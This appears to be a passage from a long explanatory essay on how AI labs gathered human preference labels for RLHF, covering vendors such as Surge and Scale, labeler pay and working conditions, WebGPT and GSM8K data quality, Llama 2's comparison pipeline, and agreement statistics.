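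This is a stronger argument against Anthropic's policy than the low agreement rate itself. It does not support DeepMind's policy, because filtering labelers by consistency removes different people than filtering them by agreement with researchers. A labeler with settled but unusual views about harm passes a consistency filter but fails an agreement filter, while someone who guesses usually fails both.

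Consistency is also an imperfect test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who prefers one answer in 75% of settings may have a weak but real preference, and that such labels can still be useful for training. People also change their minds more often on hard questions, so a strict filter could penalize labelers for taking on difficult subjects, the same mistake Anthropic found in its peer reviews. And a labeler who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent, so a lab has to ask labelers what they thought the question meant to discover that interpretation.

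## 2021–2023: what labs handed over to Surge and Scale

Anthropic's researchers read their labelers' conversations, and DeepMind's researchers tested contractors by comparing the contractors' answers with their own. Such work takes researchers' time and limits how many labelers a team can manage. In 2021, OpenAI began passing part of it to Surge AI, a vendor that Edwin Chen had founded the year before. Josh Dzieza interviewed Chen and more than two dozen labelers for *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), an investigation for The Verge and New York magazine. Chen told him that ordinary crowdsourcing was inadequate for language, because five people's jokes cannot be combined into a majority answer.

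### What the vendor does and what the lab keeps

In a managed pool, the vendor runs the workforce day to day, while the lab writes the criteria and checks some of the finished work, though this division varied in practice. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describe two OpenAI projects that started with freelancers from Upwork and then moved to Surge. Dzieza writes that DeepMind's Sparrow had raters from Remotasks, the website through which Scale hires labelers.

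| | GSM8K | WebGPT | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | OpenAI | OpenAI | DeepMind |
| Who found most of the labelers | Surge | Surge | Remotasks, for at least some |
| Who tested newcomers | Surge, on their first five problems | OpenAI, in a paid trial | Remotasks, with an exam |
| How the work was checked | Other labelers solved each problem again | OpenAI tracked agreement on shared items | DeepMind's researchers rerated samples |

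One of the Sparrow raters, a woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna, joined a Slack room of 1,500 people. She talked with the model, chose between two replies and explained each choice in writing. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Dzieza that the researchers met every week to rerate data themselves and discuss ambiguous cases, sometimes with outside experts. The researchers kept control of the criteria through these meetings. In OpenAI's summarization project, labelers had argued over hard cases directly with the researchers, which is difficult with 1,500 people.

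### WebGPT: half the data from five people

WebGPT answered questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and quoting the pages it found. Labelers gave about 6,200 demonstrations of how the model should search and answer, and made about 21,500 comparisons. Ten contractors from Upwork supplied around 25% of the data, and 46 from Surge supplied around 75%.

The five most productive contractors supplied about half of the data. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, so the project needed about 5,100 hours of labeling. If those five also did half the hours, they averaged more than 500 hours each, or about three months full time. Using a vendor with a large workforce therefore did not spread the work widely. Each of the five supplied about a tenth of the data on average, so one person's habits could affect that much of it. The main contributors to Anthropic's 2022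 project averaged 4% each.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI kept much of the quality control. They checked newcomers' work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. They also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler judge the same ones. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The researchers counted half an agreement when one person called two answers equally good and the other chose a winner. If ties were rare, the rates corrected for chance are about 0.48 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

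These rates look lower than the summarization project's 77%, but that figure left out ties. If exactly one person chose a tie in a fifth of WebGPT's comparisons, agreement on the rest would have to be 80% to give an overall rate of 74%. So the published figures don't show that working through a vendor lowered agreement. A separate rate for each supplier would have been a better test, but Nakano and colleagues published only the combined one.

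OpenAI also asked labelers to do much more than choose the better answer. They rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, compared the answers on several qualities and then gave an overall preference. For most of the project, OpenAI required all these steps on only 10% of items. It trained the reward model on the overall preference alone and treated "better" and "much better" as the same. When the team tried using the other ratings, they did not significantly improve the reward model. Giving those ratings may still have made labelers read more carefully, but nobody tested this.

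### GSM8K: when a problem has a right answer

GSM8K consists of 8,500 school math problems with written solutions instead of preference comparisons. A vendor can check these answers because they are either right or wrong. Upwork freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and Surge's labelers wrote the rest.

According to Surge AI, OpenAI gave it six short rules and three examples. Surge looked for people with degrees in mathematics or science, and a qualified labeler reviewed each newcomer's first five problems. Surge then had two people solve every problem and rechecked it if either answer differed from the original. This caught ambiguities the writer had missed. In one problem, Nathan adds half of his 14 spare blankets to his bed and the reader must work out how much all his blankets warm him, but the answer depends on whether the bed already had a blanket.

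Cobbe and colleagues report that they had other workers re-solve every problem, then repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. In a second check on a smaller set, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. The researchers estimated that this share contained serious errors or ambiguities, and warned that subtle errors might be more common.

A later review found more faults. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 of the problems to several AI models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They report an error rate of 5% in the text, but their table lists 26 problems removed and one corrected, or 9%. They may have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's contractors. Checking whether solvers' answers agreed could also miss faulty problems. One problem gives a farm ten stalls with 20 cows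 each and then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls." Solvers who use the numbers as written without noticing the contradiction all get 22 cows per stall, so their answers match.

### What Surge claims about its work for Anthropic

Anthropic also became a Surge customer. On a marketing page, Surge AI claims that Anthropic had found it laborious to recruit skilled labelers and hard to build quality controls, and that developing labeling tools took time from research. Surge says it supplied specialist labelers, its own quality-control technology, software for launching new tasks quickly, and people to attack the model's safeguards.

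Surge's description of the problem is credible, because Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the usual checks worked poorly for their open conversations. But Surge offers little evidence for its solution. It gives no agreement rates, staff numbers or pay, and doesn't compare its data with what Anthropic had collected before. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorses Surge on the page, which confirms that Anthropic valued the service. Readers still can't tell whether the labels improved or researchers just spent less time managing people.

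### What the researchers no longer see

The two OpenAI projects differed in how much contact the researchers kept with the contractors. Nakano and colleagues thank all ten Upwork contractors by name and 25 of the 46 from Surge. Cobbe and colleagues thank "the team at Surge AI" but don't name anyone who wrote problems. They also don't report how many people wrote problems, what the writers earned or how many failed Surge's review.

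The WebGPT team paid its contractors by the hour, at a rate it didn't publish, and surveyed them three times. Most who answered enjoyed the work and considered the pay fair. The team also asked whether labelers had invented any shortcuts to work faster, which might have exposed the preference for copied sentences in 2019. It published only the ratings, not the answers about shortcuts. The surveys left out anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks, so they missed people who quit early, perhaps because they disliked the job.

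Secrecy made contact harder elsewhere. People in the industry told Dzieza that labs demand strict confidentiality because labeling tasks reveal what they are developing. Scale gave this reason for running Remotasks under another name, and most of the Remotasks workers Dzieza met did not know that Scale owned it. Several labelers found out who they were working for by asking the chatbot they were training. Experts quoted by the AI Now Institute suspect that companies also play down human feedback to preserve the impression of an intelligent machine.

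A labeler who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't easily tell whether an instruction is mistaken. The lab may receive a bad label without learning whether the labeler was careless, confused or following an outdated rule. Instructions could change a great deal, and by the time Dzieza tried a Remotasks job labeling clothes in photographs, they had grown to 43 pages.

### What labelers earned

The best-known report on pay, Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), revealed in TIME that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya, employed by the vendor Sama, to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of text passages in November 2021, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Some of the passages described child sexual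 abuse, murder and torture. The labels were used to build a content filter, according to BigDATAwire. Sama's workers were therefore doing a different job from the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers, and their wages are not evidence of what those contractors earned.

Some Remotasks work was closer to RLHF. Dzieza concludes that one Kenyan labeler had probably helped train ChatGPT for about $3 an hour, because the instructions he followed were nearly identical to OpenAI's. Other Remotasks jobs involved images, video or recorded speech, so the website's typical pay may not be what people earned for comparisons. By 2025, Outlier, another Scale subsidiary, was also advertising work for experts in biology, Malay and programming in Spanish (AFP, 2025).

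| Labelers | Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Kenya, lowest paid | Harmful text for a filter | $1.32 to $1.44 after tax | TIME |
| Remotasks, Kenya, early 2023 | Various | $1 to $3 | Dzieza |
| Remotasks, United States, 2023 | Various, including chatbots | $10 to $25 | Dzieza |
| Surge's apparent worker websites, mostly in the United States, 2023 | Often chatbots | $15 to $30 | Dzieza |
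| Outlier, 2025 | Expert knowledge | $30 to $50 advertised | AFP |

The figures from 2023 come from interviews and job listings, so they show a range rather than an average. Kenyan workers said Remotasks had paid $5 to $10 an hour when it arrived in Kenya. It paid by the task for most jobs and didn't pay labelers for its introductory courses, whereas Surge paid its workers for training. A labeler could spend hours on instructions and training, then complete a dozen tasks before the project ended.

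The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023) described thousands of young people in the Philippines working from internet cafes, crowded offices and their homes. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy, the Post reported that 10,000 or more worked on Scale's Remotasks platform, according to former employees, and accused Scale of routinely delaying or withholding payments. It based this on interviews, payment records and internal messages. Pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to another passage quoted in The Tynan Files. Scale told Dzieza that its economists consider skills and local living costs to ensure fair pay.

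Prices also limit how much labeler time a lab can buy. People in the industry told Dzieza that a basic comparison sold for about $1. Anna earned about $14 an hour, so $1 would pay for just over four minutes of her work. At $15 an hour, a ten-minute comparison like WebGPT's would cost $2.50 in wages, before the vendor's share.

### Which conditions affect the labels

The clearest link between working conditions and label quality comes from a Kenyan labeler who ran several accounts in different countries. He told Dzieza that he used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes and that his work received high marks for quality. When they spoke, he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria, so the buyer was getting a model's judgment instead of the human judgment it was paying for. If three of his accounts judged the same item, they would count as three labelers who agreed,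 and a majority vote would only repeat one answer.

His case is one person's testimony, but other evidence suggests that vendors don't always know who is working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering verified Outlier accounts, with the account's owner and the actual worker splitting the wage. A screening test doesn't assess a person who starts using the account after somebody else has passed it. Scale suspended accounts whose users disguised their location, including Dzieza's.

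Pay contributed to this, because some labelers faked their location to get better-paid work. One Kenyan earned twice the local rate by pretending to be in Malaysia. These reports don't show that poorly paid people label badly, since none of them compares the work of better-paid and worse-paid labelers on the same items. TIME's findings about Sama cover wages and distress, not accuracy.

The evidence against paying by the task is stronger. Some of Scale's freelancers picked the longest text in 2019, and some of Anthropic's red teamers reused templates, because working faster earned them more. Anna was paid by the hour, but her bonuses for high productivity could have encouraged similar shortcuts, although Dzieza doesn't report that they did.

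Other links between working conditions and label quality are plausible but unmeasured. One chatbot trainer on a site that Surge appears to own stopped after four hours because he expected to make mistakes if he continued. A Remotasks worker labeled body parts in photographs for 36 hours because tasks could disappear at any time. Experienced workers warned each other in WhatsApp groups about difficult, badly paid tasks. If they avoided those tasks, the hardest items would have gone to people with less experience. Workers in these groups also taught newcomers how to do a task, which could improve the newcomers' work or spread a shared mistake.

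Familiarity with the material may matter more than pay for some tasks. Surge relabeled a Google dataset that sorts Reddit posts by emotion and judged 30% of the original labels wrong. For example, Google's workers had labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Those workers were in India, while Surge used people who knew American internet culture. But Google had also removed the posts' context, and Surge was promoting its own service, so the 30% can't be attributed to the workers' location alone.

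### The market after Meta's investment in Scale

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Scale had handled confidential tasks for Meta's competitors. Sacra's investor research report, *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF*, states that leading labs now spread their work across vendors and increasingly value neutrality. It attributes some customers' moves away from Scale to concerns about trust and quality, without separating the two.

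Sacra also cites reports that Surge won business from OpenAI and Anthropic after Meta invested in Scale. Surge had worked for OpenAI in 2021, and by 2023 its customers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Labs were already using several suppliers, and Meta's investment gave Scale's other customers a new reason to do so.

Surge has grown as well. Chen put its workforce at 100,000 in 2023, while Contrary Research's *Surge AI* reports more than a million labelers and specialists. Neither number measures how many people work in a given month. Surge has also begun building environments where AI agents learn by attempting tasks. Newer companies supply experts too. The Online Journalism Awards entry for *The Invisible Labor of AI* names Mercor, which serves OpenAI and Anthropic, and its rival Handshake.

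Using several vendors makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, but each may recruit, train and pay labelers differently. Meta reported differences between vendors in its work on Llama 2. A lab could look for such differences by giving every vendor the same set of comparisons that its own researchers have judged, as OpenAI did with about 100 comparisons for WebGPT. A set that small works better for comparing groups of labelers than for ranking individuals.

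## 2023: Llama 2 and more than a million comparisons

Meta bought labels from several vendors for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama 2* that data from different vendors and platforms could make the trained model perform markedly differently. They don't name the vendors or give figures, so the cause could have been recruitment, pay, instructions or something else. They concluded that a lab has to check its data even when a vendor supplies it.

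The Llama 2 paper gave the most detailed account that a large developer had published of the volume of labels and the tests for new labelers. Touvron and colleagues disclosed less about the labelers themselves than OpenAI had. They didn't report how many labelers worked on the project, where they lived or what they earned. The acknowledgments named 15 internal managers of the labeling work but none of the labelers.

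### 27,540 demonstrations instead of millions

Touvron and colleagues first trained Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, on public collections of instructions and answers. They found many such collections too uniform and too low in quality, especially for dialogue, so they replaced millions of these examples with several thousand written by vendors' labelers. They reported that results improved notably. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, about twice as many as InstructGPT used.

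Labelers wrote both the request and the answer. Answers had to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority if a request could lead to a problematic answer. Meta reversed the order of priority in InstructGPT's training instructions, and had to decide at the start what the model should refuse. In one published demonstration, the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the labeler politely declines.

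Content managers then reviewed the answers and approved those that followed the request, fit the conversation, contained no writing errors and broke no safety rule. They could correct small faults, but if an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and explained what was wrong. The share they rejected is not public.

The researchers also compared 180 human-written examples with the trained model's own output. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive, so they moved most of the labeling effort to comparisons. They don't report how often the model's answer was as good, or whether the readers knew which answer came from a person. A rate based on 180 examples would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but they didn't need a precise figure, because a model that already writes about as well as its labelers will learn little from more of their ordinary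 answers.

### Fourteen weekly rounds

For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt and chose between two responses. The responses came from two versions of the model, with different settings for how randomly it picks words. Labelers could not call a tie, but they rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure".

Meta asked labelers to choose between two responses instead of ranking several like InstructGPT's labelers, mainly to collect a greater variety of prompts for the same effort.

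| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average length of conversation and response, in tokens (pieces of words) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |

The 14 batches contained 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic's 2022 project, and 45% of them were in the last three batches. Meta kept adding labelers, and experienced ones worked faster. If a comparison took five minutes, including writing the prompt, the last batch would have taken about 520 people a 40-hour week. People in the industry told Dzieza that a basic comparison cost about $1, and at that price the whole set would have cost $1.4 million. Meta may have paid more, since its conversations averaged almost four turns.

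Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in weekly batches, which let them gather new ones on the latest model before each round of training. They also included responses from the previous version, so they could tell from labelers' ordinary choices whether the new version had gotten worse, without extra labeling.

The comparisons became harder over time, as Meta asked for more complex prompts and the models' responses improved. The share of choices marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this shift to better models. Labelers might also have become more reluctant to call a response significantly better, which would be a form of labeler drift. Repeating one fixed kind of comparison in every batch, as OpenAI had done in its summarization project, would have helped separate the two explanations,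 but Touvron and colleagues describe no such check.

### Separate work on helpfulness and safety

Meta split the comparisons into two tasks, helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines, because a response can be both helpful and dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a bomb are an example. For the safety task, labelers wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses. The guidelines covered crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice, and suggested tactics such as false premises, role play and misspelling. Labelers then picked the safer response and marked whether each response was safe.

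Both responses were safe in 47% of these comparisons and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only one response was safe, and labelers preferred it. The researchers left out every comparison in which a labeler had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response. This removed labeling mistakes, but also cases in which a labeler thought a refusal was unreasonable. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons were discarded, so readers can't tell how often labelers disagreed that the safer response was better.

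Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In the reinforcement learning stage, they used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At this threshold, the safety model caught 55% of the unsafe responses in a test set, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. By setting this rule, Meta's researchers weighed help against harm themselves, rather than leaving it to labelers to do within a single ranking, as InstructGPT had.

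### How strength of preference becomes a margin

OpenAI's WebGPT team and Anthropic had recorded how strongly labelers preferred one response to the other but had not used this in training. Meta used it to decide how far apart the reward model's scores for the two responses should be.

In ordinary training, the penalty for a comparison depends only on the lead, meaning the chosen response's score minus the other one's. Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the lead:

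penalty = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(lead − m)))

The researchers tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, m was 3 for "significantly better," 2 for "better," 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better." In the smaller set, the values were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one. If the labeler called the chosen response negligibly better, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler called it significantly better, the larger margin raises the penalty to 2.13, and the lead would have to grow to four points to bring the penalty back to 0.31. Training therefore pushes much harder to widen the lead when the labeler called the response significantly better.

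In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores reflects only how often labelers would choose the higher-scoring one, so a small improvement that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than a big one that divides people. Adding the margin makes the gap also reflect how much better labelers thought the response was, but the gap no longer translates directly into a probability.

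The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model predicted labelers' choices, in percent:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Smaller margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Larger margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The overall gain from the margin was at most half a percentage point, and the researchers don't report the uncertainty in that figure. The gain was larger where labelers saw a clear difference, and Touvron and colleagues argue that these comparisons matter most for improving the model. But the margin pushed scores toward two extremes, which can disrupt the reinforcement learning that follows.

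The method assumes that labelers mean the same thing by "significantly." Touvron and colleagues don't mention adjusting for individual labelers, as OpenAI had done in its summarization project.

The right-hand columns show that when labelers saw almost no difference, the reward model predicted their choice only slightly more often than chance. Either the labelers had chosen nearly at random, or the model could not learn their reasons. Such comparisons became more common in the later and larger batches, so the number of useful judgments grew more slowly than the total. Even so, the model's accuracy was still improving with more data when the project ended.

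### Four tests for new labelers

Meta's screening had more stages than InstructGPT's and required more writing:

| Test | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
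| 3 | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking different answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average above 4 |

Members of Meta's team answered the third test beforehand, and applicants had to match their preferences on at least 27 questions, or 87%. This threshold is higher than InstructGPT's 75% and slightly higher than DeepMind's 85%, but the three aren't directly comparable because the questions may have differed in difficulty.

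With only 31 questions, luck also mattered. If the questions are independent, an applicant who agrees with the team 80% of the time in the long run would have about a 23% chance of passing, and one who agrees 90% of the time would have about a 19% chance of failing. The other three tests would catch some of these mistakes, though they partly measure different skills.

Three of the four tests required writing, although most of the project's labels were comparisons. Labelers also had to write prompts, and Anthropic had conjectured that people who write well are better judges. Touvron and colleagues could have used their data to check whether applicants who scored high in writing also had high agreement in the third test. They report neither those results nor how many applicants passed.

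### What the agreement figures measure

Meta published agreement figures for its final evaluations but not for the 1.4 million training comparisons. For those, Touvron and colleagues say only that labelers agreed more often when the two responses differed clearly.

Three people compared each pair of responses for helpfulness on a seven-point scale, using more than 4,000 prompts. Agreement corrected for chance was between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on the models. It was near the bottom of that range for the largest Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT, where Llama won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. When two models are this close, many pairs of responses are close too, so people can disagree without being careless. An earlier trial with five people per pair had not significantly changed the results or the agreement.

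Labelers' agreement on safety ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's responses. Touvron and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but it is less impressive than it looks because they used Gwet's coefficient, which assumes very little agreement by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. With two categories, the coefficient sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of one category.

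Two raters who call 95% of responses safe at random will agree on 90.5% of them, as in Artstein and Poesio's example of statements and requests. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at only 9.5%, so these raters score (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.90. Scott's pi or Cohen's kappa would give them about zero. Meta's raters used a five-point scale, so the exact numbers would differ, but the same problem arises whenever unsafe responses are rare. Touvron and colleagues also found lower agreement on batches from models that broke the rules more often, which fits this explanation. Those batches better test whether raters could recognize an unsafe response, and agreement on them was still at least 0.70.

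### Are people better judges than writers?

Many of the researchers initially preferred demonstrations, because each one gives the model more information than a choice between two responses. By the end of the project, they considered people more useful as judges. Labelers' writing varied a great deal, and a model trained to imitate it also learns from the worst examples. Imitation also can't make the model better than the best writers among the labelers. But labelers can recognize when a response is better than any they could write.

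Meta's safety work supports this. The model's safe responses were often more detailed than what the average labeler wrote, so the team stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand. OpenAI's book project is better evidence, because it tested demonstrations with and without comparisons. Meta ran no such experiment. It changed the data, the models and the training method together, and its check of 180 examples compared writing quality, not the value of demonstrations and comparisons as labels.

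The comparison with art holds better for style than for facts. A labeler can enjoy a poem without being able to write one, but needs some knowledge or a source to notice a wrong date. In the evaluation against ChatGPT, people sometimes preferred Llama's answer to a factual question for its style when both answers were correct. That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it becomes a problem when only one answer is right and the labeler can't tell which. Anthropic's labelers, for example, rewarded links that didn't work. Meta's helpfulness evaluation also left out coding and reasoning, where mistakes can be especially hard to see.

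Each comparison also teaches a model less as the model improves. The weekly batches that convinced the researchers that comparisons were valuable contained more and more pairs that labelers could hardly tell apart. Even then, comparisons may still be the better use of a labeler's time.

Demonstrations remained useful for teaching something new. To give Llama 2-Chat a sense of time, the team collected 1,000 examples tied to particular dates, such as a question about how long ago Barack Obama became president, where the right answer depends on the date of the question. A labeler comparing two responses that both ignored the date would have had no good answer to choose. After training on the examples, the model handled dates consistently in a few dozen manual tests.

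### Judges can choose only what the model offers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a later study from Meta (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), examines this limit: whether comparisons can capture people's values when all the responses come from language models. In the paper's example, someone tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular answer. If the model offers only secular answers, no labeler can express a preference for faith-based comfort, however carefully the lab recruited them.

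The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that the team had selected to represent different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

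The usual method, randomly sampling four responses from a model, produced at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. More randomness did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

To test what a model could learn from each kind of data, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to favor traditional values and compared its answers with the original model's. The trained model gave the more traditional answer 49% of the time when it learned from ordinary responses, which is no better than chance, and 81% of the time when it learned from the deliberately varied ones. GPT-4o, another language model, both chose between the responses and judged the result, so the experiment shows how the choice of responses limits learning, but not how well human labelers would have taught the same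 preference.

Llama 2's labelers chose between responses from two versions of one model, generated with varying randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that even responses from 21 different models did not give them enough variety. They did not test Meta's 2023 data, but Llama 2's method probably had the same weakness on questions of value.

### Disclosure after Llama 2

In *Llama 2*, a post on the release in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert praised the amount of detail at a time when research sharing was "at an all-time low." His view had changed little by September 2026. His book on RLHF describes the most advanced research as often hidden inside large technology companies. This is a general judgment about how companies train models, so it is only indirect evidence of what they disclose about labelers.

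Secrecy is one reason that labelers may get less space, and changes in training may be another. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several stages that follow a model's initial training. Another stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a developer can verify, and it doesn't need people to compare outputs. Even a complete report on a 2026 model might therefore include less about comparisons than the Llama 2 paper did.

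Meta later published a fuller account of its labelers, but for a research dataset rather than a product. Zhang and colleagues used their varied responses to build the dataset, Community Alignment, which Meta collected in two rounds in spring and autumn 2025 and made public. The whole dataset is slightly smaller than the last weekly batch of comparisons for Llama 2.

| | Llama 2 | Community Alignment |
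|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,418,091 | 233,319 |
| Labelers | Not reported | 3,603 |
| Where they lived | Not reported | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Hourly pay | Not reported | $28 to $90, depending on country and education |
| Whose standard they applied | Meta's guidelines | Their own opinion |
| Responses to choose from | Two | Four |
| Several labelers on the same prompt | Not reported for training data | At least ten on each of 2,582 prompts |

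The work was also spread much more widely than in earlier projects. The busiest labeler completed 249 conversations of up to four turns, so nobody supplied more than about 0.4% of the comparisons. In WebGPT, each of the five busiest labelers supplied about a tenth of the data.

Zhang and colleagues told labelers to ignore what they thought the company might value and to rely on their own preferences. The team therefore couldn't use the kind of test Meta had used for Llama 2, because a labeler who disagreed with the researchers might be following the instructions. Instead, the team trained every participant, gave them attention tests and had people audit their written explanations.

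Labelers explained 44% of their choices. One wrote that they preferred a response for its measured advice and for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. An auditor can check whether such an explanation fits the response without agreeing with the choice, so a lab can look for carelessness without removing people for their opinions. However, explanations take time to write and read, and a thoughtful one doesn't prove that the labeler would choose the same response again.
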